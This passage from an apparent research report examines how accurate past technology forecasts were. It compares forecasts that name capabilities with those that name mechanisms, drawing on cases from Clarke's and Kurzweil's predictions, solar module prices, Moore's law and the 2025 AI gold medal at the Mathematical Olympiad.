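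Karnofsky gives totals for all predictions of 30 years or more and for the purely technological ones. Subtracting one from the other gives this comparison, which leaves out the ambiguous cases:

| Writer | Technology only | Technology with economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 correct (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

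All three forecasters did better on their predictions about technology. This is fairly good evidence that impacts are harder to predict than technologies, though Asimov's 73 percent is uncertain because another eight of his technological predictions were ambiguous. It is not evidence that capabilities are easier to predict than mechanisms, because Arb's technology category contains both. Karnofsky complains that many of Clarke's predictions were "deep in the weeds" of how rocketry might work, which would make them mechanism forecasts.

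Arb's scorers also rated the difficulty of each prediction, from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for something prescient with no trend behind it. Heinlein did worse on difficult predictions, getting only 1 of 17 right, but Clarke and Asimov did better on them. Clarke got 58 percent of his difficult predictions right, compared with 47 percent overall, and Asimov got 48 percent, compared with 44. The numbers are small, and the scorers, who knew the outcomes, may also have found a prediction more impressive when it had come true. If so, difficulty ratings made in hindsight are a poor substitute for a baseline.

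Scoring forecasts on this scale took Arb about eight weeks. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tried to automate part of this work with language models, using one newspaper article by Asimov. Arb's readers had found 14 predictions in it. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, found 15, and another model matched 10 of these to Arb's. Seven of the 10 received the same score as Arb had given. Spicer suspects that o1 left out two of the four predictions it missed as unrelated to technology, and merged the other two, a space station and a return to the Moon, into similar predictions about space. Merging or splitting predictions can change the hit rate even if everyone agrees about what happened. Spicer did not try to automate the category or difficulty ratings, so using language models to classify many forecasts as being about capabilities or mechanisms would be new work.

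### Sorting individual items again

Muehlhauser lists the four best-rated and four worst-rated of Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts. Neither Albright nor Muehlhauser assigned the labels in the middle column below, which are new to this report.

| Forecast, shortened | Kind | Panel's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication worldwide and locally, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes" | Capability | Among the best |
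| Pervasive business use of computers | Impact | Among the best |
| Direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers | Mechanism | Among the best |
| Many applications for lasers and masers | Mechanism | Among the best |
| Human hibernation for months or years | Capability | Among the worst |
| Human hibernation for hours or days | Capability | Among the worst |
| Inexpensive, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence | Capability | Among the worst |
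| Nuclear explosives for excavation, mining, power and other uses | Mechanism | Among the worst |

One in four of the capability forecasts came true, compared with two in three of the mechanism forecasts. This is the reverse of what we would expect from Gilfillan's argument about equivalent inventions, but it means little because these items are the extremes of a list of a hundred, and hibernation appears twice. Still, they show some of the ways each kind of forecast succeeds or fails.

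The communication forecast worked as a capability forecast should. Kahn and Wiener predicted the result, suggested some mechanisms with a "perhaps", and would have been right even if engineers had found a different one. They were also right about light pipes, since optical fibres now carry most long-distance traffic. The hibernation forecasts left the method just as open, but nobody found one.

The laser forecast also succeeded because it could come true in several ways. Gilfillan pictured a need that many devices could meet, while Kahn and Wiener predicted a single device and listed many uses for it, including sensing, measuring, communication, cutting, welding, power transmission, illumination and weapons. Only some of these had to work out. So a mechanism forecast can also be robust if it names a component with many possible uses and does not insist on any one of them. Nuclear explosives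 also had a list of uses, but all of them had the drawback of requiring a nuclear explosion. A literal-minded judge might still have given some credit, because the Soviet Union carried out more than a hundred nuclear explosions for civil purposes before 1989.

The RAND report offers a larger sample, because Mullins's data include a verdict for each item. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires over several rounds, to forecast the world of 1984 and 2000. One consecutive run of records in Mullins's data contains 27 of their forecasts, excluding those on population and birth rates. This section classifies 15 as capabilities, such as a permanent lunar base, automatic translation and artificial life in the laboratory. Seven name a mechanism, such as fusion for energy or a satellite relay for worldwide communication. The other five are impacts,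 such as teaching machines in general use.

| Kind | Forecasts | Happened by 2018 | Happened on time (30 percent rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 15 | 5 | 2 |
| Mechanism | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Impact | 5 | 2 | 0 |

This time capability forecasts look better, with a third fulfilled compared with one in seven mechanism forecasts, but the difference could easily be chance. Rescoring the list today would add a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease, which regulators first approved in 2023, to the fulfilled mechanism forecasts. It would arguably add AI agents to the fulfilled capability forecasts, since the experts had predicted "high-IQ machines", which the analysts took to mean machines that carry out complex tasks on their own initiative.

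The space forecasts make a large difference to these counts. Seven of the 15 capability forecasts concerned the Moon, Mars, Venus or deep space, and all seven failed. They all depended on governments continuing to pay for exploration as they had in the 1960s, so they are closer to one mistake than to seven. Without the space forecasts, five of the eight capability forecasts came true and none of the four mechanism forecasts did. Gilfillan would have expected that pattern, but it rests on only twelve forecasts, and two of the five successes are debatable. One says only that anti-submarine techniques would advance "greatly". The other predicted regional weather control "beyond experimental stage", which the analysts accepted because Texas has had a rain-making programme since 1971, though there is no consensus that it works. They marked a companion forecast, about controlling the weather for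 military purposes, as failed because nobody has shown conclusively that people can control the weather.

Gordon and Helmer forecast that worldwide communication would be "enhanced" by 1984 through communication satellites and automatic translation. Only the satellites had arrived by then, and the analysts still recorded a failure because the Intelsat network achieved global coverage in 1969, 15 years ahead of the experts' date. They also recorded a failure for automatic translation, which they judged useful worldwide only from 2009, 25 years late. If they had scored the capability, enhanced worldwide communication, the forecast would surely have been a hit.

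Mechanisms can also arrive before the capability they were supposed to deliver. In the mid-1970s, NASA forecasters predicted that reusable, vertically landing heavy rockets would provide low-cost transport to orbit by 2000. The analysts who scored the forecast noted that such a rocket existed by 2018, but judged that it had not yet demonstrated the low cost. They recorded the whole forecast as a failure.

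A single score can also make a partly correct forecast look fully correct. In 1964, Clarke predicted that communications satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. Arb's scorers marked this correct, although people mostly do it through mobile phone masts and cables. The scorers seem to have credited the capability and overlooked the mechanism. That is a reasonable way to read Clarke, but it makes mechanism forecasts look better than they were.

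Anyone who sorts the forecasts today already knows how they turned out, which could bias all of these codings toward labeling failed forecasts as mechanism forecasts. A proper test would need several coders who classified the forecasts without seeing the verdicts.

### Field or kind?

The clearest pattern in the scored lists is that forecasts about computing, communication and sensing were more accurate than the rest. Albright found this, as did Kott and Perconti. Fye et al. found that forecasts about computers and robotics were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data. Any comparison of capability and mechanism forecasts has to allow for this pattern. Many of the military forecasts about command and control describe what a commander will be able to see or do, while many of those about weapons name a mechanism, such as a laser or an electromagnetic gun. A simple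 comparison could easily credit capability forecasts with an advantage that comes from forecasting information technology.

Kott and Perconti published individual ratings for only three statements, but their category averages give a rough idea of how forecasts that named a mechanism did. Their sensing category has 14 statements with an average of 0.95, so the statements lost about 0.7 of a point in total. On this report's reading, nine of the 14 name a type of device, such as foliage-penetrating radar, palm-sized drones or sensors dropped from the air. Even if those nine accounted for the whole loss, they would still average more than 0.9. So forecasts that named a mechanism did very well in this field, much better than the average for weapons, protection and vehicles.

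The scores suggest that the field matters more than whether the forecaster named a mechanism. The same forecasts might still have scored slightly higher if they had not specified the device. Several of them also name something broad, such as a small drone, which leaves much of the design undecided, and some of the devices already existed in an early form in the 1990s.

### Vague wording

Vagueness can raise or lower a forecast's score, depending on how charitable the judge is. Albright's judges agreed most about forecasts with a plain meaning. Muehlhauser's example is direct satellite broadcasting, which names its mechanism. The judges agreed least about forecasts like "New techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills". Naming a mechanism can therefore make a forecast easier to judge, although it can also make the forecast more likely to be wrong.

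Two of NASA's forecasts about the same quantity show how much harder a precise forecast can be to get right. In the first, NASA predicted that the US space programme would return more data from space between 1975 and 2000 than it had in 1974. The analysts marked this as a success. In the second, NASA predicted that imaging satellites would return at least 10 trillion bits a day in 2000, more than five times what its Terra satellite was sending at about that time. This forecast failed, and the analysts found that nothing had reached that rate even by 2017. Both forecasts predict a capability without specifying how the data will travel. The data file contains the second forecast twice, in slightly different words from different pages, and so counts the failure twice. The analysts gave one copy a 3 for interpretation and the other a 2, which suggests that their interpretation scale is only approximate.

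Whether a forecast is scored as correct sometimes depends on how the analysts interpret it. Gordon and Helmer's experts expected "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000. The analysts considered several meanings. If it meant vaccines against individual diseases, these had existed since the early 1900s. If it meant one vaccine against several diseases, that existed by 2002 at the latest. They chose a universal vaccine against all or most infections, which nobody has made, so they scored the forecast as a failure. They reasoned that experts who expected people on Mars were probably being ambitious here too. That is sensible, but it means the score depended partly on how bold the experts' other forecasts were.

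The RAND report also predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight, rocket-type weapon by 1984, but soldiers had carried the bazooka since 1942. The analysts suspected they had misunderstood the forecast. Mullins's table of outliers includes a 1964 forecast, presumably this one, that came true 42 years before its predicted date.

### Rewording, missing verdicts and missing forecasts

Scorers usually have to rewrite forecasts before they can judge them, and this can change what kind of forecast they are judging. Besides removing hedges, Kott and Perconti merged similar statements from different authors, reducing 95 statements to 81. If two authors had predicted the same capability by different means, the merged statement could keep the capability and lose the means. Mullins's analysts instead split compound forecasts into parts. They also used a fixed dictionary, in which "substantial"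 growth meant more than 30 percent and "likely" meant that the event would occur, and they excluded sentences containing "may" or "could". Such rules would presumably have removed the parenthetical "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes" from Kahn and Wiener's forecast, leaving a pure capability forecast. Removing only the "perhaps" would have made it a mechanism forecast.

Mullins's analysts left about 43 percent of the assessable forecasts unverified, because they ran out of time or could not find good enough evidence. Counting all of these as failures would lower the success rate from 35 percent to 20, and counting them all as successes would raise it to 63. The true rate is probably well inside that range, but nobody knows whether the unverified forecasts are typical. Mechanism forecasts might go unverified more often, because public sources may contain little about the state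 of an obscure component, whereas statistics offices publish population figures every year. Kott and Perconti also excluded technologies that were too sensitive to assess using open literature.

None of these studies counted important technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps their most serious limitation, since an army that fails to foresee a weapon can suffer as badly as one that prepares for a weapon that never comes. The omission probably makes mechanism forecasts look more accurate than they were. Someone who listed ten devices and got six right has a hit rate of 60 percent, even if the most important device was an eleventh that made worldwide communication cheap. A forecast of cheap worldwide communication would have covered that device without naming it.

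## When do performance trends hold, and when must the forecaster know what drives them?

A forecaster can use a steady trend to predict what level a capability will reach, and when, without specifying the mechanism. Albright credited such trends for the success of computing forecasts. Forecasts from quantitative trends did best in Mullins's data, and other researchers have tested such forecasts on dozens of technologies, with mostly encouraging results. But some well-known trends have stopped, and people who knew how the devices worked anticipated at least one of those stops.

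### How a trend can outlast each technology

Around 1940, engineers built some of the first automatic computers from relays, switches in which an electromagnet moves a metal contact. Moving the contact takes a few milliseconds, and better relays could not shorten that by much. Vacuum tubes control a stream of electrons instead, so they can switch thousands of times faster, but they run hot and burn out. ENIAC, an American computer finished in 1945, had about 18,000 of them. Transistors did the same job in a small piece of solid material and used far less power. By the late 1950s, the main difficulty was wiring so many transistors together by hand. The integrated circuit solved this by putting the transistors and their connections on one chip.

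Like each kind of lamp in Martino's example, each of these technical approaches followed an S-curve, with performance rising slowly, then fast, then levelling off. On a single graph of speed for all four kinds of computer, the S-curves overlap and each reaches higher than the last. The envelope curve is the line that runs along the top, touching each S-curve in turn. Hetman wrote in *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 report for NATO's aerospace research group, that envelope curves are often straight lines on a logarithmic vertical axis, which means growth is exponential.

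Suppose each new approach has a ceiling ten times higher than the last and reaches it ten years later. The best available performance then rises tenfold every decade, or about 26 percent a year, even though each approach stops improving. If the gap between approaches grows to 20 years, the rate falls to about 12 percent. The growth rate therefore depends on how often successors arrive and how much better they are. While an approach is levelling off, the graph looks the same whether a successor will arrive in five years or never.

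Hetman expected envelope curves themselves to flatten in the long run, and noted that writers had been using the same few examples for a decade. Two figures in the report show the danger of extending such curves. The first plots speed of travel from trains through cars and aircraft to chemical rockets, then continues to nuclear rockets and interstellar spacecraft on a time axis that ends in 2000. The second extends the speed of US combat aircraft exponentially past Mach 6 (six times the speed of sound). The F-35, which entered US service in 2015, reaches about Mach 1.6, less than the F-4 Phantom of the 1960s. Air forces had come to value other qualities more, such as being hard to detect by radar. An envelope curve allows for a change of engine, but a trend can also end because users no longer want more of what it measures.

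### Tests on dozens of technologies

Koh and Magee (2006) measured information technology by its functions, such as storing, transmitting and processing information, regardless of the device. Farmer and Lafond (2015) list them in *How predictable is technological progress?* among several researchers who found that exponential improvement is common well beyond computing, though usually slower.

Hindcasting is a stricter test of whether a trend was predictable than fitting a smooth curve to past data. Researchers make a forecast using only the data available at some past date, then compare it with what happened. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used this method to compare six formulas for how costs fall, across 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data each. The formulas included a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by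 a constant percentage every year, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* (2026) puts the fall for solar modules at 26.7% per doubling.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law did almost as well. The most elaborate formula, which combined the two, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Errors grew the further ahead the forecasts went. The team's forecast for the cost of electricity from home solar panels had an expected error of about a factor of two for 2020, 11 years after the data ended, and more than a factor of five for 2030.

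The two leading laws, Moore's and Wright's, are hard to tell apart because production also tends to grow exponentially. If a product's cost falls by 10 percent a year and its cumulative production grows by 40 percent a year, then cost falls by about 20 percent per doubling of production, and both laws fit equally well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirms that the two laws' forecast errors usually have the same sign and a similar size. But the laws differ on what drives the trend. If production stopped growing, costs would keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law and much more slowly under Wright's. A forecaster who expects such a change has to decide which law is closer to the truth, and data from the years of steady growth can't show which one is. Using Wright's law also requires a forecast of production.

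Farmer and Lafond worked out how large the errors of a trend forecast should be. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount, μ, plus a random shock, n, which later years do not undo:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The forecast extends the average of the last m yearly changes. Its expected squared error, relative to the technology's usual yearly variation, grows roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the number of years ahead. The first term comes from the accumulation of yearly shocks, and the second from estimating the slope from only m changes. With five past changes and a 20-year horizon, the terms are 20 and 80, so most of the error comes from a badly estimated slope. With 33 past changes, the second term falls to about 12.

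Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts, each based on five past changes in cost, for 53 technologies, including transistors, polystyrene and Japanese beer. The forecasts looked up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, once they allowed for the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs. Beyond 11 years, there was some sign that costs fell less than forecast. Errors were also larger for technologies that improved faster.

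The sample favours trends that continued. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster at the start of the record could not have known which ones to drop. They report that their basic results do not depend on which data they include, but the tests still measure how well one can predict technologies that are known to improve, not how well one can identify them in advance.

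They also forecast solar module prices for 2025, which people can now check. Modules cost 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013 and had been getting about 10 percent cheaper each year. For 2025, the forecasters' formula gives a median of about 25 cents and a 95 percent range from about 5 cents to $1.27. The actual price was 9 cents, according to TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*. That is between 6 and 7 cents in 2013 money, which is within the range, but the range was very wide and the median was nearly four times too high.

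Trend models outperformed experts in the one direct comparison here. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked both against the 2019 costs of six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a co-author's institute, reports that the models' medians were closer for five of the six. The models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges were also much more likely to contain the real cost. Both methods overestimated costs for five of the six, probably because policy and markets had changed across the energy sector. Meng and colleagues warn against generalising from six related technologies and horizons of at most ten years.

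### Betting on a solar cell

Solar power is a rare case in which we can compare forecasts of a price with forecasts about particular devices. For *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies* (2008), Curtright, Morgan and Keith asked 18 specialists in 2007 about 26 types of solar cell. Modules then cost about $3.50 per watt in bulk. The specialists estimated the probability that each type would reach $1.20 per watt or less, and 30 cents or less, by 2030 and by 2050. They also estimated the probability that at least one type, listed or not, would reach those prices.

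| Forecast for 2030 | Experts' answers in 2007 | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Some cell type costs $1.20 or less | All 18 gave at least 70% | Reached |
| Some cell type costs 30 cents or less | 7 of 18 gave more than 50% | Reached |
| A particular cell type costs 30 cents or less | For each type, at most 2 of 18 gave more than 50% | Reached by crystalline silicon |

The experts' forecasts for the type of solar cell that won were worse than their forecasts that didn't name a type. Crystalline silicon, the oldest type, had about 98 percent of the market at the end of 2025, according to VDMA's *ITRPV 17 Edition* (2026), an industry roadmap. At most two of the 18 experts had thought crystalline silicon more likely than not to reach 30 cents by 2030. But the same people answered all the questions, so this compares types of forecast, not types of expert. Their low odds were also right for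 the many experimental cells that never became commercial products, so their average accuracy over all 26 types might be quite good.

The more serious mistake came from reasoning about mechanisms. Prices had not fallen as expected over the previous decade, even though capacity had grown nearly tenfold. Curtright and colleagues suggested two explanations, a temporary shortage of silicon or slower learning in a maturing industry, and concluded that in either case prices below $1 would probably require a new class of device. The shortage turned out to matter a great deal. Lam et al. (2018), in *A sunny future*, report that the price of purified silicon fell from $350 per kilogram in 2008 to between $12 and $17 in 2016. The experts they interviewed called this drop the most important factor in the fall in costs.

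Thin-film cells, which use a very thin layer of material instead of a silicon wafer, had looked like a strong rival. Slides from NREL, the US renewable energy laboratory, show their share of US-based production rising from 29 percent in 2005 to 65 percent in 2007. Lam et al. attribute silicon's eventual advantage partly to how the industry was organised. A supplier could improve the saw that cuts the wafers or the paste that forms the contacts without anyone redesigning the rest of the production line. Thin-film makers had more integrated processes and could not borrow improvements as easily, a difference that a forecaster would have missed by comparing only the physics of the cells.

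The interviews by Lam et al. are also a counterexample to the idea that mechanisms are harder to predict. In 2016, their 16 experts expected silicon to remain the main product for large-scale electricity generation, and so far they have been right, though silicon was already so dominant that this was a fairly safe mechanism forecast. Their cost forecasts did worse. For one common type of silicon module, their best estimates for 2030 ranged from 16 to 46 cents per watt, but average prices had already reached 9 cents by 2025. Some of that gap may be misleading, because the experts were estimating production cost, and a glut can push prices below cost. In 2025, factories could make about twice as many modules as they shipped.

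### Moore's law and the end of Dennard scaling

Intel co-founder Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. The trend has lasted well. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) reviews work by Zhang and colleagues, who fitted the trend to processors from 1970 to 2014. The transistor counts for 2014 to 2018 all fell within their forecast ranges.

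For decades, clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, rose along with the transistor count. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had explained why in 1974. When engineers shrink a transistor, they can reduce its voltage in the same proportion. Its power use is roughly its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) times the voltage squared times the clock speed. If they divide all the dimensions and the voltage by 1.4, the capacitance also falls by a factor of 1.4, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then needs about half the power and half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip and run 40 percent faster without making it hotter.

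This stopped working in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. A transistor that switches at a lower voltage also leaks more current when it is off, roughly ten times as much for each tenth of a volt. If the voltage stays at about one volt, a smaller and faster transistor uses as much power as the old one, so a chip with twice as many transistors produces twice the heat. Manufacturers held clock speeds at around 3 to 4 gigahertz (billions of steps per second) and used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip.

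The industry's own forecasts missed this change. The 2001 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which chip makers wrote together, projected clock speeds of about 11.5 gigahertz for 2010 and nearly 29 for 2016. Most processors on sale in those years ran at less than 5. The roadmap was partly a set of targets. Vanston, in *Better Forecasts, Better Plans, Better Results* (2003), notes that Intel and others set research goals by extrapolating Moore's law. This may have helped the transistor trend continue, but setting targets for clock speed did not stop transistors from leaking current.

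Whether computing "kept improving" therefore depends on the measure. Clock speed describes how a processor works more than what a user gets from it. Performance kept rising quickly on tasks that many cores can share, such as drawing the images in a video game. But if a tenth of a program's work has to run in sequence, adding cores can't make it more than ten times faster. A forecaster who chose a measure closer to the user's needs would have done better, but would still have needed to know which programs the user ran.

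### Scoring Ray Kurzweil

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, built much of his work on exponential trends, so his record has become a test case for forecasting from them. Dan Luu, a software engineer, reviewed the predictions of well-known futurists and put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent, while Kurzweil's own estimate is 86 percent.

Luu mainly criticizes Kurzweil for looking at the shape of a curve and ignoring what produced it. For computing, Kurzweil plotted points from silicon chips together with one much older point from before silicon, fitted a curve that bent upwards, and concluded that the rate of growth was itself growing. The upward bend is the most important feature of this envelope curve, and very little data supports it. According to Luu, engineers at the time expected the fastest improvement to be temporary and the end of Dennard scaling to be near, and university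 courses taught this. If so, the people who wrote the roadmap surely knew it too, but they still projected rapidly rising clock speeds. Knowing the mechanism helps only if the forecaster uses that knowledge to adjust the forecast.

Kurzweil also applied exponential growth to fields where the data did not show it. In 2001, he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu puts the actual gain then at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from fewer early deaths, so it is weak evidence of how long the longest-lived people will live. Plotting the trend properly would have avoided the mistake without any knowledge of biology.

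The 86 percent figure includes 115 of 147 predictions graded as correct and another 12 graded as "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. Without those 12, the figure is still 78 percent, so lenience about dates explains little of the gap. The choice of predictions probably explains more. Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009, while Luu graded a Wikipedia list, drawn from several books, that an article had cited in support of the 86 percent. They also read the predictions differently. If a prediction says that people commonly use some device, one scorer might call it true because shops sell the device, while another might call it false because few people own one.

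Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, asked volunteers to score Kurzweil's predictions. They rated fewer than half of those for 2009 as true or mostly true, and only about a quarter of those for 2019. These are probably the fairest figures, because they don't depend on the judgment of Kurzweil himself or of one critic. His method also seems to have done worse at longer range, as one would expect if small errors in a growth rate compound.

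Luu found better records among people with deep knowledge of their field. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google, scored 50 percent. Luu also praises Microsoft's early leaders for their understanding of where computing was going, though their predictions were too vague about timing to score. But Luu chose these people from memory because they had done well, so the comparison cannot show how many knowledgeable people did badly. The economist Bryan Caplan had the best score, 100 percent, and mostly made cautious bets against other people's bold claims. Such bets require some judgement about which claims are bold, but not necessarily much technical knowledge.

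### Using mechanisms without predicting them

Luu criticizes how Kurzweil arrived at his forecasts, which does not imply that Kurzweil should have published forecasts about mechanisms. Someone who understood leakage in 2001 could have used that mechanism to forecast a capability, correctly predicting that ordinary desktop processors would still run below 5 gigahertz in 2011. They would not have needed to mention voltage or guess what manufacturers would do with the extra transistors.

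A forecaster can also predict a mechanism from a trend alone. In 2008, someone could have extended the rising share of thin film in US solar production and wrongly predicted that it would take over the world market.

*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Sievert et al., 2024) describes a method for forecasting the cost of new energy technologies that separates judging a design from predicting its cost. Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much engineers must customise them for each site. Experts tend to predict costs badly, so the researchers instead matched these ratings to the rates at which costs had fallen for similar technologies. In a test on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. The researchers already knew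 how those three had turned out, so a test on newer technologies would be more convincing. Still, the method uses what experts know about a design without requiring them to predict which design will succeed.

Even a forecaster who only extends a trend line must make some assumptions about mechanisms, such as what counts as a single technology. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows this for electrolysers, machines that use electricity to make hydrogen from water. Even with the same learning rate, the forecasts differ considerably depending on whether the forecaster assumes that factories making one type of electrolyser learn from those making another.

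Extrapolation also assumes that whatever has driven the trend will continue. Vanston considers it sound when the controlling factors are well defined and fairly constant, and of little use when they are changing. Hetman likewise advised forecasters to "get behind the trend" and treat any change in its causes as a warning. Gambhir (2021) suggests also checking for limits on materials and efficiency. This is good advice, but it is easy to overdo. Curtright and colleagues examined what was driving the solar trend, found a plausible reason for it to slow, and made a less accurate forecast than simple extrapolation would have. A known physical limit, such as leakage in transistors, is a much stronger reason to depart from a trend than a few disappointing years.

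The cost of reaching orbit shows how these judgements can affect a forecast that names no mechanism. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds that launch costs have followed Wright's law closely, with a faster decline since about 2010. Its central forecast is that the cost will fall from about $3,800 per kilogram today to $300 in 2040 if the mass launched keeps growing as it did between 2010 and 2025. A more cautious version uses the average growth over 30 years. Much of the recent growth came from one company, SpaceX, launching satellites for its own Starlink internet service, so the choice between the two growth rates depends partly on how many more satellites Starlink will need.

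## How have capability and mechanism forecasts about AI turned out?

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) for the first time. Several people had given odds on this years earlier without saying how it would happen, and many specialists had firm expectations about the method. This lets us score both kinds of forecast on the same event, which is rarely possible.

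### Odds on a gold medal

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed about how soon an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). According to Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he gave an 8 percent chance of it happening at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. The next year, a forecasting tournament asked subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) about the same milestone. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong...?*, experts gave the actual outcome an 8.6 percent chance and superforecasters gave it 2.3 percent.

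These were all capability forecasts, and they all look too low, though events with an 8 percent chance happen about one time in twelve. Christiano agreed in advance that a gold medal should double Yudkowsky's credibility relative to his own, since Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability. By the same arithmetic, Yudkowsky's credibility should rise sevenfold relative to the superforecasters'. But Christiano warned against concluding much from one bet. He had never worked on theorem proving, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

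Christiano gave a 4 percent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of these contests. He counted Problem 6, usually the hardest, unless it was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging), in which case he counted Problem 3. In 2024, an AI system solved Problem 6, which only five human contestants managed. But Problem 6 was algebra that year and Problem 3 was combinatorics, so Problem 3 counted, and the system failed to solve it. In 2025, Problem 6 counted, and no AI solved it. Christiano was therefore right, but anyone who remembered only "the hardest problem" might have marked him wrong.

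### The method that specialists expected

In 2019, a group of mathematicians and computer scientists announced the IMO Grand Challenge, which was to build an AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They proposed giving the AI the problems in Lean, a computer-checkable formal language, and having it write its proofs in Lean too. In 2020, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, told Quanta Magazine that if Lean entered that year's contest, "we'd probably get a zero". OpenAI later built a formal prover with the challenge in mind and described it as still very far from the best students.

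The challenge required a formal system as a condition, which is different from forecasting that one would be needed. When systems that wrote ordinary English won gold, one Lean user concluded that the assumption of a formal system had "turned out to be weak" (Thaman (2025), in *gdm claims gold medal*). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician involved in the challenge, replied in the same discussion that its intent was "absolutely to demand" interactive theorem provers and open-source methods, because he wanted to promote them. Another Lean user, Rute (2021), had decided years earlier that the heart of the challenge was simply whether a computer could win gold. The organisers of the AIMO Prize, a later competition, instead required solutions that humans could read.

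There were still good reasons to bet on formal systems. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explained that natural-language systems can produce plausible but wrong steps, whereas a computer can verify a formal proof. DeepMind's AlphaProof system combined a language model with a search for proofs in Lean. Together with a specialised geometry program, it solved four of the six problems in 2024 and scored 28 points, one point short of gold. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the system took up to three days on some of them, while students get four and a half hours for three problems. DeepMind also tried a natural-language system that year and reported that it showed "great promise".

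Shortly before the 2025 contest, the research group Epoch AI published separate odds for the two methods in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025). It gave AlphaProof a 70 percent chance of gold if Google released its results. It gave a 60 percent chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, enough for bronze or silver, but only a 5 percent chance that one would solve Problem 3 or 6, or solve any problem creatively. In *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025), a Lean user likewise guessed that the best general language models would score between 8 and 21 points and that Google's internal system would score above 30.

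Language models from Google and OpenAI then solved the same five problems, each scoring 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold. Google's model worked "end-to-end in natural language" within the time limit (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). OpenAI's model also wrote its proofs in natural language, without tools or internet access, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025). Willison also reports that OpenAI had turned down an invitation to a formal version of the contest because it was working on general reasoning.

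| Forecast | Chance given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Some AI wins gold by 2025 (superforecasters, 2022) | 2.3% | Yes |
| Some AI wins gold by 2025 (Christiano) | 8% | Yes |
| Some AI wins gold by 2025 (Yudkowsky) | At least 16% | Yes |
| AlphaProof wins gold in 2025 (Epoch AI, weeks before) | 70% | Google announced no AlphaProof result |
| A language model solves Problem 3 or 6, or is creative (Epoch AI, weeks before) | 5% | Yes, Problem 3 |

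Epoch AI's forecast is the best support in this case for forecasting capabilities rather than mechanisms. If AlphaProof had a 70 percent chance of winning gold, then the chance that some AI would win gold was at least that high, and one did. A forecaster who had been as confident about the method would have been wrong, with only weeks to go. But the advantage appeared late, because in 2022 people who left the method open still thought the medal very unlikely.

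The formal method wasn't far behind. In 2024 a formal system finished one point short of what would have been the first gold-level score, though it exceeded the time limit. In 2025 the start-up Harmonic also reached gold level, with computer-checked proofs (*Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, 2025). ByteDance Seed (2025) scored 30 points with another formal system after three days, enough for silver, and later completed the first five problems. So it would have been correct to forecast that a formal system would reach gold level by 2025, but wrong to forecast that one would be the first AI to do so.

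The outcome that Epoch AI gave a 5 percent chance happened partly because Problem 3 was unusually easy that year. In Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the same forecaster replied that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, and that the models had solved them without much creativity. The models failed to solve the last problem, which did need creativity. That seems a fair defence of the view behind the forecast, but the forecast also named Problem 3, and a language model solved it. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reports that Huawei and Xiaohongshu both announced full marks at the 2026 Olympiad, including on the hardest problem.

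### Checking the method

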